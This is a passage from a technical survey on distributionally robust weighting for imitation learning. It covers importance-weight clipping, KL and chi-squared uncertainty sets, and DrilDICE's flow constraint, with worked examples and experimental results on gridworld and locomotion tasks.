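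Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, show that the probability ratio can be huge even when the two distributions are close overall. In the driving example, no event's probability changes by more than about 0.1, and the ratio is huge only because its denominator is so small.

### Effective sample size

The effective sample size measures how much data is left after weighting. Suppose the weights are fixed in advance, and the losses on $n$ demonstrations are independent with the same variance $\sigma^2$. The weighted average then has variance $\frac{\sigma^2}{n^2}\sum_i w_i^2$, while a plain average of $m$ losses has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives $m = n^2/\sum_i w_i^2$. Because the weights average 1, the mean of $w_i^2$ is 1 plus the mean of $(w_i-1)^2$, so

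$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (w_i - 1)^2}.$$

For the ten demonstrations with losses of 0.1, 0.5 and 2.0, the effective sample size at temperature 1 is about 7.6 with chi-squared weights and 4.8 with exponential weights. Lowering the exponential temperature to 0.5 reduces it to 1.5. CVaR of the worst 20% gives an effective sample size of 2.

These figures are rough, since DRO weights depend on the losses and hard cases may have more variable losses than easy ones. They are still a useful warning, because a policy trained with an effective sample size of 2 is largely fitting two demonstrations, however large the dataset is.

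### Clipping and flattening the ratio

Engineers can accept some bias in exchange for steadier weights, most simply by clipping every weight at a maximum $B$. Wang and Goel use $\mathbb{E}_p[\max(w - B,\, 0)]$ to measure how much of the target's probability the clipped weights no longer represent.

Clipping can control variance while losing little of the target distribution. In one example, the training distribution is uniform between 0 and 1 and the exact weight is $1/(2\sqrt{x})$. The average squared weight is infinite, so the usual variance formula gives no finite limit. Clipping the weights at $B$ makes that average finite and removes only $1/(4B)$ of the target distribution's probability mass, or 2.5% at $B = 10$.

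Choosing $B$ is harder. Cross-validation, which compares settings on held-out data, can give a different answer for each random split because the fitting criterion contains squared weights, so a few samples can dominate it. Wang and Goel instead suggest penalizing the extra flexibility that a high cap allows. They tested different caps on wildlife photographs from new camera locations, using a method that outputs a set of possible species and should include the right one 80% of the time. The average rate stayed near 80% with low caps but fell clearly short with caps of 40 and 80.

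Another option is to raise the ratio to a power $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. A power of 1 leaves the exact weights unchanged, and a power of 0 makes them all equal. Kimura and Hino (2023), in *Information Geometrically Generalized Covariate Shift Adaptation*, show that the weighted data then follow a blend proportional to $p^{1-\kappa}q^{\kappa}$. Exact weights give the right answer with unlimited data, while any lower power keeps some bias towards the training distribution. Spencer and colleagues often use this method to shrink very large estimates, and choose the power by validation.

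The relative density ratio divides the target's probability by that of a mixture, $(1-\alpha)p + \alpha q$, instead of by $p$. This gives the weight $w/(\alpha w + 1 - \alpha)$, which is at most $1/\alpha$. A smaller $\alpha$ keeps the weights closer to the exact ratio but raises this limit.

The following table shows these methods applied to a log of 10,000 moments, 1% of which require braking, when the target is a city centre where 10% of moments require braking. The weights in the last two columns are rescaled to average 1.

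| Weights | Weight on a braking moment | Braking's share of total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1 | 1% | 10,000 |
| Exact ratio | 10 | 10% | 5,500 |
| Relative ratio, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 5.3 | 5.5% | 8,300 |
| Ratio clipped at 5 | 5 | 5.3% | 8,400 |
| Ratio to the power 0.5 | 3.2 | 3.2% | 9,500 |

With so many moments, an effective sample size of 5,500 is large enough, and flattening the weights only makes them less accurate. Flattening would make more sense for the 0.03% events, where the exact weights leave an effective sample size of about 290.

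### Does the uncertainty set contain the real target?

All of these weights start from where the policy will work. DRO starts from where the policy now errs, so it needs no forecast.

The worst-case loss is guaranteed to be an upper limit on the target loss only if the uncertainty set contains the target distribution. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*, add that the set must not be too pessimistic. A single model should be able to do well on both the target and the rest of the set. Otherwise, training gives up performance on the target to guard against distributions that will never occur.

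The exact weights for a target determine the smallest radius that includes it. The next table gives the smallest radius that lets a kind of event rise to 10% of the data.

| Rise in share | Largest weight | KL radius | Chi-squared radius | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 10 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 55% of the data |
| From 0.03% to 10% | 333 | 0.49 | 16.6 | 2.9% of the data |

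For CVaR, the set contains the target if no weight exceeds the cap of $1/\alpha$. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) proves that this is equivalent to no event becoming more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely. CVaR over the worst 10% therefore includes the target in the first row, but the second row requires the worst 0.3%.

The event is 33 times rarer in training in the second row than in the first. The KL radius is about 3.4 times larger, and the chi-squared radius is 40 times larger. A modest KL radius can therefore include large shifts towards very rare events, which is useful for protecting them, but it gives little control over the effective sample size. Putting equal weight on 61% of the data and none on the rest also gives a KL divergence of 0.49, but the effective sample size is then 61% instead of 2.9%. A chi-squared radius of $\rho$, by contrast, guarantees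 an effective sample size of at least $n/(1+2\rho)$, and CVaR guarantees at least $\alpha n$.

An uncertainty set that includes the target distribution doesn't guarantee that the policy is trained for it. A KL radius of 0.14 lets the adversary raise the weight on braking from 1% to 10%, but it can do the same for any other 1% of the log. If the policy is worse at merging, the extra weight goes there, and the radius only limits how much weight braking in the city centre can get. These sets also allow mixes of situations that no single policy could produce, because they ignore the Bellman flow constraint that links each situation to the ones before it.

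### What the radius and the temperature control

If losses lie between 0 and $M$, a KL radius limits how far the average loss can move. Since $w - 1$ averages zero, subtracting the constant $M/2$ from the loss changes nothing, so

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_q[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_p[\ell]\big| = \big|\mathbb{E}_p[(w-1)(\ell - \tfrac{M}{2})]\big| \le \tfrac{M}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_p|w-1| \le M\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)/2}.$$

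The last step uses Pinsker's inequality, a standard result about the KL divergence. Half the average of $|w-1|$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event.

In the ten-sample example, the exponential weights have a KL divergence of 0.34 and the largest loss is 2. The average loss can change by at most 0.83 under the bound, and it rises by 0.59, from 0.33 to 0.92. For the policy that never brakes, the bound on the rise in the city centre is 0.27, and the true rise is 0.09.

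The same inequality means that a KL radius of 0.01 can change the average loss by at most 0.07 when losses lie between 0 and 1, so the robust objective stays close to the ordinary average. A larger radius protects against larger shifts, but it reduces the effective sample size and often worsens the average loss.

The ceiling $M$ matters because some losses are unbounded. The logarithmic loss, for example, goes to infinity as the policy's probability for the expert's action approaches zero. *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (2024) considers sets that allow a small fraction of probability to move to any possible event, including events absent from the data. With an unbounded loss, the worst case over such a set is infinite, however small the fraction. If a set only allows existing demonstrations to be reweighted, the worst case can't exceed the highest recorded loss, but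 one extreme loss can still dominate.

With a fixed radius, unlike a fixed temperature, multiplying all the losses by the same positive number doesn't change the weights the adversary chooses. As training proceeds, the policy may therefore keep concentrating on the hardest demonstrations after the differences in loss have become too small to matter.

With a fixed temperature, the weights become more equal as the losses do. If the hardest loss in the ten-sample example falls from 2.0 to 1.5, the KL divergence of the exponential weights at temperature 1 falls from 0.34 to 0.16. However, no particular target stays inside the set throughout training. The appropriate temperature also depends on the units of the loss, so switching a steering error from radians to degrees would make the weights far more extreme unless the engineer adjusted the temperature.

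An unconstrained adversary can prevent learning. *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) tested a trained adversary on an artificial task with two groups of points, one 50 times larger than the other. Without a constraint on the adversary, training diverged, and accuracy was about 50% both overall and on the worse group. With a KL constraint, accuracy averaged over ten runs was 77% overall and 58% on the worse group, compared with 85% and 50% for average-loss training.

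### Starting from an estimated target

An engineer with an imperfect forecast of the target distribution can centre the uncertainty set on that forecast instead of on the raw data. *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* (2024) does this with an estimated density ratio, which it uses to turn knowledge of the training distribution into an uncertainty set for the target.

With a KL penalty, the change to the weights is simple. If $\hat r_i$ is the estimated ratio for demonstration $i$, replace $w_i\log w_i$ in the penalty by $w_i\log(w_i/\hat r_i)$. The same derivation as before then gives

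$$w_i \propto \hat r_i\,e^{\ell_i/\lambda}.$$

The importance ratio accounts for where the policy is expected to operate, and the exponential factor adds weight where its loss is high. Suppose 8% of city-centre moments are forecast to require braking, and the policy's loss is 0.5 on braking and 0.1 elsewhere. At temperature 1, braking gets 11.5% of the total weight. If the exponential factor is applied to the raw log without the ratio, braking gets only 1.5%, with the same losses and temperature.

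A good forecast also permits a much smaller set. If the true share is 10%, a KL set centred on the 8% forecast needs a radius of only 0.0025 to include it, compared with 0.14 for a set centred on the raw log. But a poor forecast can be worse than none. If the car ends up on roads just like those in the log, the set centred on the forecast needs a radius of 0.05 to include them, whereas a set centred on the raw log includes them at radius zero. An estimated ratio may also have very large values, and centring the set on it does not remove them, so clipping is often still necessary.

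*Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance* (2022) studies rules for assigning treatments to people when even the target mix of people is uncertain. It puts one uncertainty set around the outcome for each kind of person and another around the mix. Because the two sets are independent, a program can first find the worst outcome for each kind of person and then find the worst mix.

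### How do engineers choose the radius?

The most direct way to choose the KL radius is to start from a specific shift. If a team wants protection against braking becoming ten times as common, the calculation above gives a radius of 0.14. This treats the radius as a design decision. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) lists this option alongside validation and statistical confidence.

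The statistical approach looks for the smallest radius that contains the distribution behind the data with a stated confidence, which is the goal in *Local-discrepancy ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2026). One way to estimate this radius is the bootstrap. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) repeatedly draws new samples from a weighted reference distribution, measures how far each lies from the reference, and uses a high quantile of those distances to set the radius.

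Such a radius accounts for sampling error, which is usually much smaller than the shift caused by a change of surroundings. For a log of 10,000 moments sorted only into braking and ordinary, 95% confidence requires a KL radius of about 0.0002. Covering the shift to the city centre requires a radius about 750 times larger.

*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) instead selects a radius at which the robust objective is high enough to serve as a warning, meaning that it is at least as large as the realised average loss on at least 90% of validation batches. The method reports the average validation loss but doesn't use it to choose the radius. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trains a program to predict a suitable radius. The training objective needs one term to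 stop the radius from collapsing towards zero and another to stop it from growing too large.

Choosing the radius with the lowest average validation loss, as many engineers would, favours a small radius almost by construction if the validation data come from the same source as the training data. Average-loss training already minimises the same kind of loss, and any extra weight on hard cases pulls the policy away from that objective. A larger radius can have a lower validation loss only if it happens to improve general accuracy.

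Michel and colleagues' results show that average accuracy can be misleading. They used film reviews in which a meaningless opening word, "so", nearly always went with one verdict, so a classifier could do well by looking for that word. Average-loss training scored 95.1% overall and 2.2% on the worst group of reviews. DRO with a KL set scored 92.5% and 28.1%, and group DRO with the true groups scored 77.9% and 67.7%. Choosing by average accuracy would have rejected group DRO, which was by far the best method for the worst group. On photographs of birds, however, the KL set did slightly better than average-loss training on both measures.

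A larger uncertainty set gives a higher worst-case loss for the same policy, so policies trained with different sets can't be compared by their own worst-case losses. *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* instead keeps the adversaries from different stages of training and scores every policy against all of them. It discards any adversary whose KL divergence exceeds $\log 10$, the divergence that results from putting equal weight on a tenth of the data and none on the rest.

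In a test on similar reviews, the researchers used this score to decide when to stop training, and the chosen policies averaged 32% accuracy on the worst validation group. Stopping at the best average accuracy gave 0%, and stopping with knowledge of the true groups gave 51%. When the same three methods were used to choose the adversary's settings, including its temperature, they gave 36%, 31% and 38% respectively. These differences are small compared with the spread of about 12 points between runs, so the evidence for worst-case validation is much stronger for deciding when to stop than for choosing the temperature.

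## Which situations should a robust imitator guard against?

The radius and the temperature limit how far an adversary can move the weights. For an imitator, it also matters which situations gain weight, because situations come in sequences. For example, a car can be halfway across a junction only if it has entered the junction. If the uncertainty set doesn't account for these sequences, the policy may train for a mix of situations that no driver could produce.

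In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (2024), Seo, Lee and colleagues proposed guarding only against mixes of situations that can occur. They studied recordings in which every action is correct but the mix of situations differs from the expert's. For example, a sensor that often breaks down in summer would record too few summer situations.

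### Three situations and three uncertainty sets

Their appendix has an example with three states, which we can picture as a delivery robot at a door, on a path or on the grass. Each run starts at the door, where the right action leads to the path and the wrong one to the grass. From the path or the grass, the robot can stay or cross to the other. After each step the run continues with probability $\gamma = 0.9$, so it lasts 10 steps on average. The expert walks to the path and stays there, so it spends 10% of its steps at the door and 90% on the path.

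Suppose an imitator errs at the door 20% of the time, makes no errors on the path, and never leaves the grass once it is there. Its average loss on the expert's mix is $0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02$. One run in five is wrong from start to finish, so the robot averages 2 errors per run. If the recorder usually switched on late, so that only 1% of the recorded moments are at the door, the average loss on the recordings is 0.002, although the robot makes just as many errors. The classic bound of $T^2\epsilon$ gives $100 \times 0.02 = 2$ errors on the expert's mix, which matches the actual average, but only 0.2 on the recorded mix, a tenth of the actual average.

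A robust method would put more weight on the door, but how much depends on the uncertainty set. Adversarially weighted cloning allows every distribution over the recorded situations, so the adversary puts all the weight on the door.

Distributionally robust behaviour cloning (DR-BC) guards only against distributions within a chosen total variation distance, or radius, of the data. In the worst case, probability equal to the radius moves from the easiest situations to the hardest. A radius of 0.05 raises the door's share from 1% to 6%, and a radius of 0.5 raises it to 51%.

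This radius only weakly limits the weight of a single demonstration. In the example of ten demonstrations with losses of 0.1, 0.5 and 2.0, a radius of 0.1 doubles the weight of the hardest one, removes one easy one, and leaves the rest at 1, including the one with loss 0.5. In a log of 10,000 moments, the same radius lets the adversary give a single moment a weight of 1,001.

Seo and colleagues' own method, DrilDICE, adds the requirement that the distribution could arise from some policy acting in the world. If $d(s,a)$ is the stationary distribution, meaning the discounted frequency with which a policy meets situation $s$ and takes action $a$ there, then it must satisfy the Bellman flow constraint:

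$$\sum_a d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{\bar s,\,\bar a} T(s \mid \bar s, \bar a)\, d(\bar s,\bar a).$$

Here $p_0(s)$ is the probability that a run starts in $s$, and $T(s \mid \bar s,\bar a)$ is the probability that action $\bar a$ in situation $\bar s$ leads to $s$. The equation means only that every visit to a situation either starts a run or follows from a previous situation.

No action leads back to the door, so the sum is zero there and the door's share is $1-\gamma = 10\%$ under every policy. The 6% and 51% that DR-BC allows are therefore impossible. The policy determines how the other 90% is split between the path and the grass.

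The expert's mix always satisfies the flow constraint, so adding the constraint to a total variation set never removes that mix. The worst-case loss over the smaller set therefore bounds the loss under the expert's mix at least as tightly as before.

### From the flow constraint to a weight

DrilDICE combines the flow constraint with a penalty. Let $d_D$ be the distribution of the data, $\ell(s)$ the policy's loss in situation $s$, and $\lambda$ the temperature. The adversary maximises

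$$\mathbb{E}_{d}[\ell(s)] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{d_D}\big[f(w)\big], \qquad w(s,a) = \frac{d(s,a)}{d_D(s,a)},$$

subject to the flow constraint. The convex function $f$ determines the distance, so $f(w) = w \log w$ gives the KL divergence and $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ gives the chi-squared divergence.

To handle the constraint, attach a multiplier $\nu(s)$ to the flow equation of each situation and add the results to the objective. Each visit to $s$ then costs the adversary $\nu(s)$ and earns it $\gamma\nu(s')$ for the next situation $s'$. Collecting the terms that multiply $w$ gives

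$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[\nu(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{d_D}\big[w\,e - \lambda f(w)\big], \qquad e(s,a) = \ell(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')] - \nu(s).$$

The original problem is to maximise over $w$ the smallest value over $\nu$. Strong duality lets us reverse the order and find the best $w$ for a fixed $\nu$ first. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives $e = \lambda f'(w)$, and since weights can't be negative,

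$$w = \max\Big(0,\ (f')^{-1}\big(e/\lambda\big)\Big).$$

This is the weight from an ordinary $f$-divergence penalty with $e$ in place of the loss. We don't need to require separately that the weights average 1, because the flow equations, summed over all situations, already imply that the total probability is 1.

Training alternates between two updates. The first holds the policy fixed, computes $e$ and the weights from the recorded transitions, and adjusts $\nu$ to lower the expression above. The second holds the weights fixed and adjusts the policy to lower the weighted loss $\mathbb{E}_{d_D}[w\,\ell]$. The method uses the recorded next situation in place of the average over $s'$, so it needs no simulator.

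The two extra terms in $e$ make the weight depend on where a situation leads. If $\nu$ is high where the policy will go on to make many errors, then $e$ is large when the policy will make more errors from the next situation than from the present one. For example, if a moment has no loss but $\nu$ rises from 0.5 to 1.0, its $e$ is $0 + 0.9 \times 1.0 - 0.5 = 0.4$. If another moment has a loss of 0.3 but $\nu$ falls from 1.0 to 0.2, its $e$ is $0.3 + 0.18 - 1.0 = -0.52$. With a chi-squared penalty at temperature 1, the moment with no loss gets a weight of 1.4, and the other gets 0.48.

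Seo and colleagues wanted to use total variation for a fair comparison with DR-BC. Its function is $\tfrac12|w-1|$, whose slope jumps from $-\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac12$ at $w=1$, so $f'$ has no inverse. They replace it with a smooth approximation, the soft total variation function $\tfrac12\log\cosh(w-1)$. The slope is now $\tfrac12\tanh(w-1)$, and the weight becomes

$$w = \max\Big(0,\ 1 + \tanh^{-1}\big(2e/\lambda\big)\Big).$$

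For the two moments above, this gives weights of 2.1 and 0. The weight grows without limit as $e$ approaches $\lambda/2$ and is zero when $e$ is below about $-0.38\lambda$. Soft total variation therefore separates the demonstrations much more sharply than chi-squared does at the same temperature.

### How much choice does the adversary have?

Seo and colleagues present their uncertainty set as the distributions that some policy could produce, but the weights can only rescale recorded actions, all of which are the expert's. In the example, the expert's actions never lead to the grass, so the grass must have a share of zero and the path 90%. This leaves only the expert's own mix, so the weights are 10 at the door and 0.91 on the path, regardless of the policy's losses or the temperature.

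This holds beyond the example. Let $V(s)$ be the policy's total discounted loss along the expert's route from $s$, so that $V(s) = \ell(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$. Any multiplier can be written as $\nu = V + \mu$ for some function $\mu$. Substituting this into $e$ leaves $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\mu(s')] - \mu(s)$, which does not contain the loss. The best $\mu$ doesn't depend on the loss either, because $V$ only adds a constant to the rest of the objective.

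If the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, and the data cover every situation the expert meets, an exact solution gives the exact importance weights for the expert's mix of situations. The adversary has no choice of weights, so it would arrive at the same ones if it minimized the loss instead of maximizing it.

In practice the losses do affect the weights, because the program enforces the flow constraint only approximately. It represents the multiplier with a function of limited flexibility and may stop adjusting it before it is optimal. On the locomotion tasks it also draws the starting situations from the whole dataset, since the data contain few true starts. The target then becomes the mix of situations the expert would produce if runs began at random points in the data. The experiments therefore test the combined effect of correcting the mix of situations and emphasising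 high losses.

### Four Rooms

Four Rooms is a small gridworld in which an agent moves up, down, left or right through four connected rooms to a goal. Seo and colleagues built eight distorted datasets, each with the share of one room or one action set to 40%. This was a large change for Room 3, which made up 8.9% of the original expert data, and for left moves, which made up only 1.6%. The change was small for Room 1, which started at 34.2%, and for down and right moves, which fell slightly from about 45% each.

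The policies were too simple to fit every situation, so the weights could make a difference. The researchers trained a cloned policy, computed the weights once from its errors using the KL divergence, and trained a new policy with those weights. They repeated each experiment 50 times and ran each policy for 100 episodes. Scores run from 0 for random moves to 100 for the expert.

The comparison included two more methods that use the flow constraint. DemoDICE does not use the losses and finds the distribution closest to the data that satisfies the constraint. OptiDICE-BC uses best-case weighting, which is DrilDICE with the sign of the loss reversed, so it gives more weight to situations where the policy already copies the expert well. The table gives the mean score over the worst 25% of episodes. The last column averages the eight datasets.

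| Method | Flow constraint | Favours | Room 3 | All eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | No | Neither | 55.3 | 59.9 |
| Adversarially weighted cloning | No | High losses | 55.5 | 60.0 |
| DR-BC | No | High losses | 55.9 | 60.5 |
| DemoDICE | Yes | Neither | 59.6 | 62.7 |
| OptiDICE-BC (best case) | Yes | Low losses | 76.8 | 74.5 |
| DrilDICE (worst case) | Yes | High losses | 80.2 | 77.3 |

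DrilDICE had the highest score on the worst episodes in all eight datasets, which is direct evidence that a method of this kind can improve bad outcomes. The mean over all episodes didn't fall. In Room 3, the mean was 95.0 for DrilDICE and 88.5 for cloning.

In the Room 3 case, the weights had to correct errors in situations that were rare in the recordings but common in the expert's behaviour. The distorted data had made Room 3 common, and the cloned policy chose the right action in 26 of the 27 states there. Its errors were in the other rooms, where the expert spends most of its time.

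Emphasis on high losses explains little of DrilDICE's average improvement over cloning, since best-case weighting has the opposite emphasis and still achieves about 84% of it. In Room 3 the two methods differ by 3.4 points, with standard errors of 3.9 and 3.4. Both have the flow constraint, which is the obvious candidate for the rest of the gain, but DemoDICE also has it and gained only 2.9 points on average. With an exact solution, all three methods would have had the same weights, so the approximations clearly mattered. Tuning may also have mattered, since Seo and colleagues list ten temperatures each for DrilDICE and OptiDICE-BC but no such setting for DemoDICE.

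DR-BC may not have had a fair test here, and it might do better with a well-chosen radius. A total variation distance can't exceed 1, but seven of the ten radii the researchers listed are 1 or more, which taken literally would impose no limit. On four of the eight datasets, DR-BC's scores match those of plain cloning to two decimal places.

### Simulated locomotion

The larger experiments used expert data from D4RL, a standard collection of datasets for learning without further practice. The tasks were Hopper (a one-legged robot), Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Seo and colleagues used neural networks and soft total variation, and ran each setting five times.

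They first rebalanced the data by splitting the recorded situations into those near a representative point and those farther away, then setting the near group's share to 10%, 50% or 90%. They did the same with actions. Three robots, three shares and two kinds of split make 18 settings, although the paper's text counts 15. DrilDICE had the best mean score in 17 of the 18. The exception was HalfCheetah with 10% of the data from the near group of situations, where adversarially weighted cloning scored 53.2 and DrilDICE 52.5, a difference well within the error bars.

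Some gains were large. On Walker2d with 90% of the data from the near group of situations, plain cloning scored 30.4, DR-BC 46.0 and DrilDICE 77.6. DR-BC beat plain cloning in nine of the 18 settings, but in none of the six on HalfCheetah. Adversarially weighted cloning beat plain cloning in only five of the 18, which is consistent with the concern that an unlimited adversary is too pessimistic.

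A second set of experiments varied whether the data came mostly from early, middle or late in each run, or evenly from all of it. DrilDICE was best in 11 of the 12 settings. It did worse than plain cloning (25.6 against 27.7) in the other, which was Hopper with data mostly from the middle of the run.

Each average below covers all the settings of that kind. The table gives both results for the two methods that Seo and colleagues also ran with a soft version of the chi-squared divergence.

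| Method | Rebalanced data (18 settings) | Uneven timing (12 settings) |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 28.9 | 27.5 |
| Adversarially weighted cloning | 24.7 | 23.8 |
| DR-BC | 29.7 | 25.5 |
| DemoDICE | 25.3 | 26.6 |
| Best case, soft total variation | 7.9 | 12.5 |
| Best case, soft chi-squared | 22.1 | 27.4 |
| DrilDICE, soft total variation | 57.0 | 45.8 |
| DrilDICE, soft chi-squared | 40.5 | 36.5 |

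Best-case weighting did very well in Four Rooms but did poorly here. With soft total variation, it scored below plain cloning in all 18 rebalanced settings. On these tasks, it matters a great deal whether the weighting emphasizes the best or the worst cases. The comparison supports Seo and colleagues' conclusion that DrilDICE's advantage isn't a side effect of how they implemented the flow constraint.

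Only the combination of the flow constraint and an emphasis on high losses gives a large gain. Best-case weighting and DemoDICE have the flow constraint but don't beat cloning overall, and DR-BC emphasizes high losses but roughly matches cloning. This is plausibly because the flow constraint leaves the adversary almost no room to change the weights in a small gridworld, whereas training a neural network enforces it only loosely. The adversary can then move the weights a long way, so it matters whether it moves them towards errors or away from them.

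The choice of divergence also has a large effect. Changing from soft chi-squared to soft total variation raised DrilDICE's average on the rebalanced data from 40.5 to 57.0 and lowered best-case weighting's from 22.1 to 7.9. Seo and colleagues suggest that soft total variation lets training concentrate on the samples with the largest long-term errors. Sharper weights would also do more harm when they favor the wrong samples, which is consistent with the drop in best-case weighting's average. Part of DrilDICE's lead over DR-BC may therefore come from the soft function, which DR-BC didn't use.

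No weighting could replace missing data. On HalfCheetah, behavior cloning scored 72.7 and DrilDICE 77.1 when the training data came mostly from early in the episode, but they scored 2.4 and 5.7 when it came mostly from late in the episode. A robot that hasn't learned to start running seldom reaches the situations in the late data.

These tables report average scores, so they are weaker evidence about the worst outcomes than the Four Rooms results are. In a third set of experiments, which used short segments of runs as training data, the researchers also measured performance in the worst 25% of episodes. DrilDICE's results in those episodes generally improved with more segments, except on Walker2d. The researchers also found only a weak correlation between a policy's error and its score. With complete, undistorted runs, DrilDICE learned from fewer demonstrations than the other methods, so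 it may also help when data are scarce but not distorted.

### When the expert is noisy or the world changes

DrilDICE assumes that the expert's actions are correct and that the robot will work in the same environment as the expert. Other robust imitation methods drop one of these assumptions, so they need a different uncertainty set.

Bashiri, Ziebart and Zhang deal with imperfect experts in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (2021). Their method, DROIL, uses only certain averages from the demonstrations, such as how fast the driver went and which lane the car was in, instead of relying on individual recorded actions. The uncertainty set contains every possible demonstrator whose behaviour has the same averages, and the learner minimises its loss against the worst of them. The adversary therefore chooses a policy rather than weights for the demonstrations. With a logarithmic loss,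 DROIL gives the same result as maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an established method that matches these averages while assuming as little else as possible about the expert.

An earlier algorithm for this game searched a set of deterministic policies that grows exponentially with the number of situations and steps. Bashiri and colleagues instead optimise over the frequencies of situations and actions, subject to the Bellman flow constraint. On their largest grid navigation problem, this cut training time from 4,970 to 881 seconds, with nearly the same travel cost.

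DROIL also did well against three earlier methods in a simulated three-lane highway with deliberately noisy demonstrations, both in predicting the best action and in the reward its policy would earn. Two of those methods got worse with more demonstrations, as the noise became more apparent. DROIL needs a known model of how actions change the situation, and these tests had few enough situations for a program to list them all.

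To guard against changes in the world, such as a heavier robot or a slippery floor, the uncertainty set should contain different dynamics. DR-BC was designed for such changes, so Seo and colleagues tested it outside its original use. *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* (Agrawal, Jain and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same kind of change and adds a flow constraint. Its adversary changes the dynamics, and the uncertainty set contains the mixes of situations that the same expert would produce under the changed dynamics.

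They prove that if a change in dynamics moves each step's outcome by at most $\rho'$ in total variation, then it moves the stationary distribution by at most $\rho'/(1-\gamma)$. The bound quickly becomes loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a change of 0.01 per step gives a bound of 1, which any two distributions satisfy.

Agrawal and colleagues can't include the new dynamics in their flow constraint, because there is no data from those dynamics. They instead give a frequency to each triple of situation, action and next situation, so that the constraint involves only these frequencies. The same steps as in DrilDICE then lead to a weight of the same form, $\max(0, (f')^{-1}(e/\tau))$, where $\tau$ is a temperature that the program adjusts to stay within a fixed radius.

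The researchers trained policies on demonstrations from unmodified simulators, then changed gravity, joint stiffness, damping or motor strength and ran each policy 100 times. As the changes grew, cloning's reward dropped sharply, DR-BC's fell more slowly, and the new method's fell least on Hopper, Walker2d and the four-legged Ant. On HalfCheetah, the new method did best under changes in stiffness but declined faster than DR-BC under heavy damping and friction. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to tuning. They chose their method's settings on Ant and used them for every robot, while DR-BC had separate settings for each. DR-BC's steady lead over cloning in these tests is the best evidence for DR-BC, which was designed for this kind of shift.

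It is less clear why the new method works. In a simulator without random forces, an action in a given situation always has the same result, so the recordings contain only one next situation for each pair of situation and action. Reweighting them can't represent a world in which the action leads somewhere else. By the same argument as for DrilDICE, only the distribution of the demonstrations then satisfies the flow constraint exactly, so every weight would be 1 and the method would reduce to behaviour cloning. The gains therefore probably depend on approximations. One is that the program treats every recorded situation as a possible start.

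### Robustness without loss weights

Some recent work in control theory is also called "distributionally robust" but doesn't reweight demonstrations. In *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) train the policy to match both the expert's actions and how those actions change when the situation changes slightly, which reduces the build-up of the policy's own errors. While the machine runs, a separate adaptive controller counteracts disturbances and errors in the model. The controller guarantees a limit on how far the distribution of situations can drift, and adding it doesn't change how the policy is trained.

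Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, also train the policy against a worst case. Their adversary moves each recorded situation, within a limited distance, to where the policy copies the expert worst, so it can reach situations outside the data. The expert never acted in those situations, so the method estimates the right action from a nearby recorded action and its rate of change. A further penalty discourages the policy from entering unsafe areas.

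In their one test, a simulated drone learned to fly in a circle from ten demonstrations and then faced random disturbances. The adaptive controller kept it closer to the circle, but only the version with the worst-case loss and the safety penalty also stayed out of the unsafe region. Because they always tested these two features together, the result doesn't show how much the worst-case loss contributed.

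## Does robust reweighting of whole datasets help robots on their worst tasks?

A general-purpose robot policy learns from many datasets, which different laboratories recorded on different robots. Engineers still usually use a rule of thumb to decide how often training draws from each dataset, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which covers policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The policy $\pi_0$, for example, weights a dataset of size $n$ by $n^{0.43}$, so a dataset 100 times larger than another gets only about 7 times the weight.

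Group DRO can compute these weights instead. It works on domains, which are parts of the training data defined in advance by robot, scene, task or source dataset. The adversary moves weight between domains with the exponential update described earlier, and all demonstrations within a domain keep equal weight.

### Why raw loss favours noisy domains

A dataset's loss can be high even when the policy has little room to improve, because datasets differ in the units and speed of their actions and some demonstrators are erratic. As with the faulty night camera earlier, plain group DRO then keeps adding weight to reduce a loss that no policy can remove.

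*ProMix* (Sima, Xue and Guo, 2026) illustrates this with two domains. In domain A, noise in the demonstrations keeps every policy's loss at 0.90 or more, and the current policy is already at 0.90. In domain B, the current policy has a loss of 0.60 and could reach 0.20. Group DRO moves the weight to A because its loss is higher, although further training there cannot lower the loss.

The remedy is the excess loss, with a frozen, ordinarily trained policy as the reference model. If the reference has a loss of 0.90 on A and 0.50 on B, the current policy's excess loss is 0 on A and 0.10 on B. Writing $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model's parameters, the objective becomes

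$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g\big[L_g(\theta) - L_g(\theta_{\text{ref}})\big],$$

and the weight now moves to B.

The reference's losses are constants, so for any given weights, the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters is still $\sum_g q_g \nabla L_g(\theta)$. The reference therefore affects training only by changing the weights, and the policy doesn't learn to imitate it.

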